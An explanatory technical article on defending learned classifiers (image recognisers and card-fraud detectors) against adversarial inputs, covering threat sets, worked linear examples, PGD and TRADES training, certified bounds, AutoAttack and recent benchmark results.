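# Defending learned classifiers against adversarial inputs with attack data, utility and distance functions, and linear bounds

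## What it means to defend a classifier against adversarial inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might name the animal in a photograph or label a card payment "fraud" or "legitimate". A learned classifier gets its rule from examples. Its designers choose the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in it, called weights, until the outputs match the labels on a large set of training inputs as closely as possible. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of such calculations, are the best-known kind. Logistic regression, which amounts to one weighted sum of the input's features, is another kind and remains common in fraud detection.

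Most of these classifiers compute a score for every class and output the class with the highest score. The margin of an input is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means the classifier is correct, and a larger one means the scores would have to change more before the output changed. Clean accuracy, the usual measure of quality, is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

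Clean accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial input has been deliberately changed so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" for test images with changes too slight for a person to notice. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took an image of a panda that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly. They worked out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error more, then moved every pixel by 0.007 in that direction, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows the resulting picture, which still looks like a panda but which the network classifies as a gibbon.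 The error is odd because the two pictures look identical. As *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) points out, an error on a picture that no longer resembled a panda would be trivial.

In fraud detection, the attacker has no reason to care whether a change is imperceptible. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) describes a toy detector with two features, the amount of a payment ($200) and the device that sent it (an Android phone). The fraudster alters these until the detector stops flagging the payment, and there is no way to say whether a switch from Android to iPhone is "imperceptible". *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which studies attacks on card-fraud detectors, also drops imperceptibility from the attacker's goal. It adds that fraudsters can choose some features, such as the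 amount, but cannot change others, such as the fixed features of the card.

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on 284,807 real payments, 492 of them fraudulent. Their logistic regression caught 92% of the frauds in the test set, but 56% after they shifted each feature of the detected frauds by up to 2.2 in the direction that hurt the detector. This is better evidence of the detector's sensitivity than of what a fraudster could do, because 28 of the 30 features are principal components, anonymised mixtures of the raw data that a fraudster can't set one by one.

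### The threat set

No classifier can withstand every possible change to its input, because changing enough pixels can turn a photograph of a panda into a photograph of a gibbon, and "gibbon" is then the right answer. A defence therefore needs a stated threat set, which is the set of changed inputs it should withstand for a given original input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes specifying this set the first step towards any guarantee.

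The usual choice is a norm ball, the set of all inputs within some distance ε of the original, where ε is the radius. Two ways of measuring distance dominate:

- In the l-infinity ball, no single feature changes by more than ε. Every feature may change by that much at once.
- In the l2 ball, the ordinary straight-line distance from the original is at most ε, so a large change to one feature uses up the allowance for the others.

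The difference grows with the number of features. Shifting each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 image by 0.1 keeps the image inside the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 but moves it a straight-line distance of 2.8. Feasibility constraints usually rule out part of the ball, since pixel values must stay in their legal range and payments must be positive.

For images, the ball is a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, describe it only as a common proxy for something hard to define. The ball fits payments worse. In one altered fraudulent payment that Fok and colleagues print in full, the same allowance of 2.2 moved the time stamp negligibly, from 48,884 to 48,886.2, but moved one of the anonymised features from −0.002 to −2.2.

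For a fixed threat set, a classifier is robust at an input if the margin stays positive at every point of the set. Its true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which this holds. High clean accuracy does not imply high robust accuracy. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example in which the task is to tell vertical lines from horizontal ones. The vertical images are very slightly brighter overall, so a classifier that only adds up the pixels makes no mistakes, but a tiny uniform change in brightness can reverse any of its answers. A classifier that outputs the same class for every input is perfectly robust in their sense, since no change alters its output, but it is useless.

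### A linear classifier, worked in full

Take two features, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B. Class A gets the score 2x₁ and class B gets x₂ + 0.5. For an input whose correct class is A, the margin is

$$f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5.$$

At the input (1, 0.5) this gives 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the classifier is right.

Now suppose an attacker can move each feature by at most ε. Lowering x₁ reduces the margin by two per unit, and raising x₂ reduces it by one. The two changes are independent, so the strongest attack makes both in full. The lowest margin in the l-infinity ball is therefore 2(1 − ε) − (0.5 + ε) − 0.5 = 1 − 3ε. At ε = 0.2 this is 0.4, which is positive, so the input is safe and no attack method can find a point in the ball that changes the output. At ε = 0.4 the point (0.6, 0.9) has margin 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the classifier outputs B. The lowest margin reaches zero at ε = 1/3,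 the critical radius for this input.

The 3 in the formula is the sum of the absolute weights, |2| + |−1|. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for any linear classifier, an l-infinity attacker with radius ε can lower the margin by exactly ε times that sum. For the l2 ball, the rule uses the length of the weight vector instead, here √5. The l2 distance from the input to the nearest error is the margin divided by that length, which is 1/√5, or about 0.447, and the nearest such point is (0.6, 0.7). So at radius 0.4, the same classifier is safe on this input in the l2 ball and unsafe in the l-infinity ball, and a claim of robustness is meaningless unless it specifies the threat set.

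The effect of an attack is modest with two features but can be large with hundreds, because the sum of absolute weights grows with the number of features while ε stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why changes too small to see can have large effects. Each change contributes almost nothing, but all of them push the score in the same direction. Their logistic regression for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by 0.25 in the worst direction. Random noise does far less harm because its pushes mostly cancel. Fawzi and colleagues tested a linear classifier on 4s and 5s, with images scaled to length 1. Well-chosen changes flipped its answers at an average length of 0.08, while random noise could reach a length of 0.97 before it flipped more than 1% of answers.

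The rule can also be used to check published attacks. Fok and colleagues report that the share of frauds caught levelled off at 56% as they raised ε beyond 2.2. A linear classifier should show no such plateau, because its worst-case margin keeps falling in proportion to ε. Unless the feature values are limited, it misses every fraud once the radius is large enough. They suggest that large changes push the payments too far from their original distribution, but the margin of a logistic regression does not depend on distance from the data. The plateau more likely comes from how they ran the attack, so their 56% is best taken as an upper bound on the share of frauds the detector catches at that radius.

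### Training against the worst case

Training needs a number to push down, and that number is the loss. It is small when the margin is large and positive, and it grows as the margin falls and turns negative. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training inputs as they stand. Robust training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

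$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input with correct class y, S(x) for the threat set around x, L for the loss, and 𝔼 for the average over inputs. The inner maximisation, inside the brackets, searches the threat set for the point with the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the average of that loss. Mądry and colleagues point out that the inner problem is that of attacking the classifier and the outer problem is that of training a robust one. A small enough worst-case loss at an input guarantees that no point in its threat set is misclassified.

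For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximisation has a closed-form solution. The attacker can lower the margin by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the trainer subtracts that amount from the margin before computing the loss, as Goodfellow and colleagues do for logistic regression. This requires no search, so training takes hardly more computation than usual.

The calculation above does not carry over to deep networks. It worked because a linear classifier has the same weights at every input, so the worst direction is known in advance. Many deep networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Inside the threat set, a unit may be on for some inputs and off for others, and each combination of on and off makes the network a different linear classifier with its own worst direction. Tjeng,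 Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, counted such units in a small network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. On average, about 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs could be either on or off within an l-infinity radius of 0.1, which allows up to 2¹²¹ combinations for a single image.

Solvers can rule out nearly all the combinations without visiting them, and Tjeng and colleagues needed only 3.5 seconds per image for this network. But it had been trained in a way that makes such proofs easier. A network of identical design, trained on attacked images instead, had about 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds per image, with some images still unresolved at the time limit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the exact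 problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method guarantees a manageable running time in the worst case. Using exact solutions in training would take even longer, because the inner maximisation would have to be solved again for every input at every step.

### Bounds from below and from above

We can still bound the worst-case loss above and below with two numbers that are easier to compute. Melis and colleagues write that the loss under an attack is at most the true worst-case loss, which is at most the loss computed from a relaxation.

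An attack gives a lower bound on the maximum loss over the threat set because the input it produces lies in that set. A weak attack finds an input with high loss but not the highest. A relaxation gives an upper bound by replacing the hard maximization problem with an easier one that covers at least as many possibilities. The maximum of the easier problem cannot be smaller than the true maximum, though it may belong to a point that the attacker could never reach.

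The two-feature example illustrates both. At ε = 0.4, an attacker who only lowers x₁ reaches (0.6, 0.5), where the margin is still 0.2, so the attack fails and the input appears safe. To bound the loss from above, we can apply the l2 rule to the smallest l2 ball that contains the l-infinity ball. Its radius is √2·ε, so the lowest margin in it is 1 − √10·ε, or −0.26 at ε = 0.4. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the attack gives 0.60, the true worst-case loss is 0.80, and the enclosing ball gives 0.83.

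In the same example, the one-feature attack finds no adversarial input until ε reaches 0.5, so it makes a vulnerable input look safe for radii between 1/3 and 1/2. The enclosing ball proves safety only up to 1/√10, about 0.316, so it cannot show that the input is also safe for radii between 0.316 and 1/3.

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that a classifier still classifies correctly after a given attack. It is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might break more inputs. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that the classification stays correct over the whole threat set. It is a lower limit, because it leaves out any robust inputs for which the proof failed.

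Tjeng and colleagues could measure both errors because, for some small networks, they computed the true figure for every test image. The table shows their results for one network design on MNIST, trained separately for each l-infinity radius. Each value is 100 minus the error rate they reported. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves the changed input in small steps. The certificates are the best from earlier work on these networks.

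| Radius ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At the smallest radius, the three robustness figures are within two points of each other, so they are interchangeable. At a radius of 0.4, the figure from the PGD attack is almost ten points above the true robustness, and the certified figure is more than thirteen points below it. PGD was a strong attack by the standards of the time, but it still missed adversarial inputs within the permitted radius.

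For larger networks, the true robust accuracy is usually unknown, and a reader has only the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy to go on. Melis and colleagues report two networks of the same design for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. They trained the first on attacked images. It has a clean accuracy of 73.55%, an accuracy of 41.99% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and a certified accuracy of roughly zero. They trained the second partly on provable bounds, and its corresponding figures are 53.69%, 36.69% and 35.84%. The first network's certified accuracy is roughly zero because the verifier settled none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, which is no evidence that the network fails on them. Its true robust accuracy could be close to 42% or far below it. The second network's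 true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point, but its clean accuracy is almost twenty points lower.

Programs that produce such proofs are called verifiers. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input, and complete if, given enough time, it finds either a proof or an adversarial input in every case. The enclosing ball in the two-feature example is sound but incomplete because it gives no verdict between 0.316 and 1/3. The solver that Tjeng and colleagues built is complete in principle, but they stopped it after 1,200 seconds per image, and a time limit can leave cases undecided. Certified accuracy requires a sound verifier, because otherwise the figure is not a guaranteed lower limit. If the verifier is sound but incomplete, the figure may be too low but is still a valid lower limit.

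### Where the three families of defence fit

Two of the three families differ in how they handle the inner maximisation. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs produced by attacking the current model, replaces the maximum with the value the attack reaches, so it minimises a lower bound. Certified training minimises an upper bound, often one from linear relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear unit with straight-line limits above and below.

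Raghunathan and colleagues argue that minimising the upper bound is safer than minimising the lower bound. The lower bound is too low where the attack is weak, so training drifts towards weights that defeat the attack but may not make the network robust. Where the upper bound is loose, it is too high, and training steers away from those weights. The argument is sound, but it concerns the safety of the procedure rather than the quality of the resulting classifier. The two CIFAR-10 networks above show how much clean accuracy can be lost by minimising the upper bound.

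The third family changes the set over which the maximum is taken. Instead of a norm ball, a defender can define the set by what a change costs the attacker and what a successful attack earns. Kireev and colleagues keep the maximisation but replace the limit on distance with a limit on cost or a minimum profit (the gain minus the cost). Other defences still use distance but measure it differently, for instance by how different two images look to a person. Because the choice of set is separate from the method for searching it, a defender can in principle combine a cost limit with attacks or with proofs.

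The choice of set also determines how useful a good result is. In the toy fraud example, a perfect certificate for payments within a few dollars of $200 covers a fraudster who tries $201, but not one who earns ten times as much after finding that $2,000 also gets through.

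## Training on attacked images with projected gradient descent

Adversarial training began with single-step attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues made their panda image with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel once, by the full ε. A defender can attack the training images this way throughout training and teach the network to give the attacked copies their original labels.

FGSM treats the loss as linear across the whole threat set. This is nearly true at small radii, where Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM lands near the same images as a stronger attack. At larger radii the loss curves, and the network can learn to resist the narrow set of images that FGSM produces without becoming robust to anything else. In their experiments, FGSM-trained networks had poor clean accuracy and no robustness to a multi-step attack. They also point to an earlier evaluation by Shaham,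 Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at a radius of 0.7, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. At any radius above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image one label, which is correct for only one of the classes, so the 70% accuracy was only due to FGSM failing to find the grey image.

### The attack and the training loop

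Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD). From a current image xᵗ, each step of the attack computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the threat set to the nearest point inside it. The usual settings for CIFAR-10 are an l-infinity radius of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used them for the strongest networks of their time. For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

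1. Shift every pixel by a random amount of at most 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted image and move every pixel by 2/255, up or down according to the gradient's sign.
3. Reset any pixel that has moved more than 8/255 from its original value to the edge of its range, and keep it within the legal values for an image.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, compute the loss on the final images with their original labels and adjust the weights to reduce it.

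Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move it anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 107. The second takes it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. It stays there while the gradient is positive, but moves back to 106 if changes to other pixels reverse the gradient's sign. FGSM cannot make this correction because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image. The ten steps add up to 20 and the allowed range is 16 wide, so a pixel can cross the whole range with steps left over.

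Adversarial training in this form takes about nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, where one pass is the work of running the network once on an image. An ordinary training step takes about three passes, and theirs takes about 27. The ten attack steps take 20 of these, and the rest go on running the network on the clean and attacked images and computing the weight update.

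Ten steps can't exhaustively search a threat set with thousands of dimensions, so the method depends on the search being good enough. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each of their datasets and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different images, about as far apart as two random points in the threat set, but the loss at those images was almost the same every time, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They added that a few isolated points with much higher loss could still exist, which 100,000 runs using the same kind of local information can't rule out.

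The CIFAR-10 model is a wide residual network, a large image classifier with many parallel channels in each layer, trained on images attacked with seven steps of PGD. The table gives its accuracy under attacks with full access to its weights.

| Attack on the PGD-trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

With ordinary training the same design reaches 95.2% on clean images, so the defence lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same class, although the same networks classified accurately after ordinary training. A small network can separate the original images but may lack the capacity to separate the whole balls around them.

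### Why a gradient at one attacked image should help

Step 4 of the procedure has a gap in its reasoning. The goal is to lower the worst loss over the threat set, and the image with the worst loss changes with the weights. Yet the procedure treats the attacked image as fixed and differentiates the loss only with respect to the weights.

Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, justifies this under certain conditions. If x* is the image in the threat set with the highest loss, then

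$$\nabla_\theta \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^*, y).$$

The left side is the gradient of the worst-case loss, and the right side is the ordinary gradient at the worst image x*, with x* held fixed. They are equal because x* maximizes the loss. A small change in the weights moves x* slightly, but a slight move near a maximum barely changes the loss, so to first order only the direct effect of the weights remains.

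The equation needs a smooth loss, an exact maximum and only one maximiser. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020) states the theorem for inner problems that are strongly concave, meaning the loss forms a single rounded hill over the threat set, and notes that problems like training robust networks do not generally have this shape. The loss of a ReLU network is not smooth, because it has kinks wherever a unit switches on or off. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem "does not strictly apply", according to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case where this approximation stops training too early. If the attack settles on the wrong image, the gradient there can be zero even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

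When several images tie for the highest loss, the worst-case loss has no single gradient. For this case, the version of the theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a set of generalised gradients, which contains every weighted average of the gradients at the tied images. Mądry and colleagues had drawn the stronger conclusion that the gradient at any one worst image yields a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) refuted this with a counterexample in which following the gradient at an optimal adversarial input increases the worst-case loss at any step size.

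When two attacks tie for the highest loss, training against only one of them can raise the worst-case loss. For example, suppose a model has two weights, both currently zero, and its loss is 1 + θ₁ + 2θ₂ under attack A and 1 + θ₁ − θ₂ under attack B, so both losses are 1. The gradient under A is (1, 2). A step of size t against it moves the weights to (−t, −2t), which lowers the loss under A to 1 − 5t but raises the loss under B to 1 + t, so the worst-case loss rises however small t is. Training against B alone likewise raises the loss under A to 1 + t. A step along the first weight only, to (−t, 0), lowers both losses to 1 − t. Finding this direction requires the gradients under both attacks, combined in the proportion of one part A to two parts B.

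For deep networks, Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with nearly equal loss around each image. These near-ties made PGD look reliable as an attack, but when they occur, a single attacked image may give a poor training direction. Latorre et al. proposed a corrected direction and found that, on CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster early in training and made training more stable than PGD did. They also report that PGD still performs better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, and that current theory doesn't account for this.

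Solving the inner problem exactly does not remove every difficulty either. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a game in which the attacker and the defender take turns making the best reply to each other's last move. It proves that even for a linear classifier the game may never converge, although it has a unique equilibrium, whose classifier is provably robust. Practical training takes small steps instead of full best replies, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows that a defender who keeps responding to the latest attack may never reach the robust classifier.

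The main evidence for PGD training is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout training, and that the resulting networks resisted attacks far better than normally trained ones.

### The TRADES loss

PGD training uses only the attacked copy of each image, and the clean copy never enters the loss. TRADES, a loss that Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses both. It starts from a way of splitting the error. An input counts against robust accuracy either because the classifier already gets it wrong or because the classifier gets it right but an error lies somewhere in the threat set. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network above got 12.7% of clean images wrong, and attacks broke roughly another 41.5%. TRADES gives each part its own term:

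$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, p is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the weight of stability relative to clean accuracy; Bartoldson and colleagues use β = 5. The inner search still uses PGD, but it looks for the image whose class probabilities differ most from those of the clean image.

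If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 on the clean image and 0.4 on the attacked one, the clean loss is 0.36 and the divergence is 0.18, so the total with β = 5 is 1.28. Raising the attacked probability to 0.6 lowers the total to 0.46. A network that gives the correct class 0.3 on both images has zero divergence but a clean loss of 1.20. The two terms can conflict, and β lets the defender choose how to weight them, which plain PGD training does not.

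### What learning theory guarantees

Statistical guarantees do exist for some classifiers. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, asked how many training examples a learner needs when an attacker will change the test inputs. Without an attacker, the standard answer depends on the VC-dimension of the class of rules the learner chooses from. The VC-dimension is the size of the largest set of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is three for straight-line classifiers on two features, because some sets of three points allow all eight labellings but no set of four allows all sixteen. For linear classifiers on d features, also called halfspaces, it is d + 1.

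Cullina and colleagues add a third output to each rule. If the threat set around a point contains both labels, the attacker can always produce the wrong one, so they mark the point "always wrong". The VC-dimension of the rules changed in this way is the adversarial VC-dimension. If its value is D, they prove that a learner needs at most

$$C\,\frac{D \log(D/\tau) + \log(1/\delta)}{\tau^2}$$

examples to come within τ of the best achievable robust accuracy in its class with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a fixed constant that they do not specify.

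They show that D is still d + 1 for halfspaces when the attacker is limited to any of the usual bounded norm balls. A larger attack radius lowers the best accuracy that any linear classifier can reach, but does not raise this limit on the number of examples needed to get close to that accuracy. They also construct other classes whose adversarial VC-dimension is arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary one.

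The theorem's guarantee is limited. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 features, so D is 3,073 for a linear classifier. Coming within five percentage points of the best robust accuracy with 95% confidence requires about 13.6 million examples, multiplied by C, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the rule with the fewest worst-case errors on the training set. PGD training is not guaranteed to find that rule, because its attacks are approximate and it uses a substitute loss. Even when every assumption holds, the result applies only to the average over future inputs.

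PGD training does not prove that a network is robust on any particular image, because PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A verifier may also fail to find a proof after training, as happened with the PGD-trained network of Melis and colleagues. Without a proof, claims about robustness depend on how hard people have tried to break the network.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most researchers now test networks with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, so that their results are comparable. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Some are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. The evaluator has no settings to tune, so a poorly chosen step size can't make a defence look stronger than it is. RobustBench is a public leaderboard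 that records AutoAttack results for published defences, together with their clean accuracy, network design and any extra training data.

The choice of attack can change which defence looks better. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with standard PGD training, both alone and with several add-on modules that rescale or suppress signals inside the network. CAS and CIFS date from 2021, and A3 is their own module.

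| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 85.04% | 56.96% | 49.12% | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| With CAS | 82.45% | 56.81% | 50.02% | 48.93% | 43.40% |
| With CIFS | 80.62% | 57.34% | 51.30% | 49.45% | 43.65% |
| With A3 | 84.37% | 62.43% | 58.66% | 57.01% | 47.28% |

Both older modules look like improvements under PGD, even with 100 steps, but under AutoAttack both are slightly worse than no module. A3 gains 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but only 3 under AutoAttack. Such modules can make the network harder for PGD to attack, so PGD figures can overstate how many adversarial inputs they remove. The AutoAttack figures are still upper limits.

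### How far scale can take it

By 2023 the best CIFAR-10 result under AutoAttack was about 71%, against nearly 100% clean accuracy for the best ordinary classifiers. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation would close the gap. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 to 100 million synthetic images. Seven versions of the image generators supplied pictures of different quality, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. In all they made more than 200 training runs and fitted formulas to the results. The main one is

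$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b} + E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants that they fit to the data. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that remains with an infinitely large network and infinite data. Poorer images raise both B and E.

Researchers can use such a formula to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. The fits indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights on more data with the same amount of computation, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost a percentage point above the larger network. This is good evidence for the formula because they made the prediction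 before testing it on a new network.

With more compute, they set a new record of 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, with 93.68% on clean images. They used a WideResNet-94-16, which is 94 layers deep and 16 times as wide as the basic design. It trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images, with one real CIFAR-10 image mixed in for every seven synthetic ones. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

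The same formula predicts that accuracy under attack will climb slowly and then level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching the level they estimate for people, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is about a billion times the computation of their largest run, so the forecast extrapolates far beyond the data. It also depends on the form of the equation. Two of their formulas include a floor on the loss, which for perfect data is 0.48 in one and 0.52 in the other. A third has no floor, and a separate fit converts losses into accuracies. The estimates support the conclusion that scale alone is hopeless with current methods. They are weaker evidence for whether the ceiling is 85%, 90% or 95%, and they don't predict what a better training method would achieve.

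### When the attacked image no longer fits its label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that a ceiling below 100% might come from the test itself. Every image in a norm ball of radius 8/255 is supposed to keep the label a person would give the original. Attacks on ordinary networks tend to produce changes that look like faint noise, but robust networks are harder to attack, and the changes that succeed sometimes alter what the picture shows.

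They collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled each attacked image and marked their confidence as low or high, as did GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model. The three people then labelled the clean versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and each person's was at least 21% lower.

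If the three would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set is 90.46%. From this, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. They also made a stricter count, in which an image stayed valid if at least two of the four judges named the original class or one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, as though the attack had changed what the image showed. The rest showed nothing clear. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

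The finding that some images in the ball change class is convincing, because anyone can look at the examples. The 10% figure is much less reliable. It comes from only three judges, all from the team that proposed the explanation, so they had a stake in the result. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the reported drop implies that the judges also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so some of their errors come from poor pictures and not from the attack. The figure could also be too low, because nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network got right, and some of those may be invalid too. The human figure and the predicted plateau are both near 90%, but these problems make the match weaker support for either number than it appears. The attacks were also aimed at the network, so the 90% doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them.

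### The present record and its price

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most recent systematic survey, compares the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026 with that of ordinary, or "vanilla", classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, a method that thins out a network's internal signals after training. It has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under attack is about one and a half points higher than that of the network of the same design that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. Two figure captions in the survey are probably wrong. One puts a ceiling of 64% on the clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models, and the other gives 64% as their highest accuracy under attack. Both contradict the survey's tables and main text, which agree with each other, and the 93.68% clean accuracy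 and 73.71% accuracy under attack that Bartoldson and colleagues measured.

Bunzel notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024. Wang (2026) has since reported higher accuracy under attack in a June 2026 preprint, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. Wang replaced the last layer of existing robust networks with one that assigns an image to the class whose typical internal representation is closest to the image's own. On the network from Bartoldson and colleagues, this raised accuracy under attack from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

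This result needs independent confirmation before it counts as a record. Wang acknowledges that the new layer makes abrupt choices that give gradient attacks misleading directions. Wang therefore designed an evaluation that attacks smoother stand-ins for the network and then adds Square Attack. That evaluation gives 74.1% on the original network, slightly above the 73.71% from AutoAttack, so it may be the weaker test. The layer also computes some of its reference points from the other images in the same batch, so the network's answer for one image can depend on which images are processed with it.

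*VanillaBench* mainly examines how much clean accuracy these defences lose. Bunzel compared each robust model with the best ordinary classifier for the same dataset and with an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The table gives averages, with losses in percentage points.

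| Dataset and threat set | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Loss against best ordinary model | Loss against similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

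The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy robust training loses, because that model often has a newer design and may have trained on far more data. The comparison by design is fairer but rough, because for about half of the models Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design and used a related one. For CIFAR-100, leaving those models out reduces the average accuracy loss from 17.47 points to 13.96.

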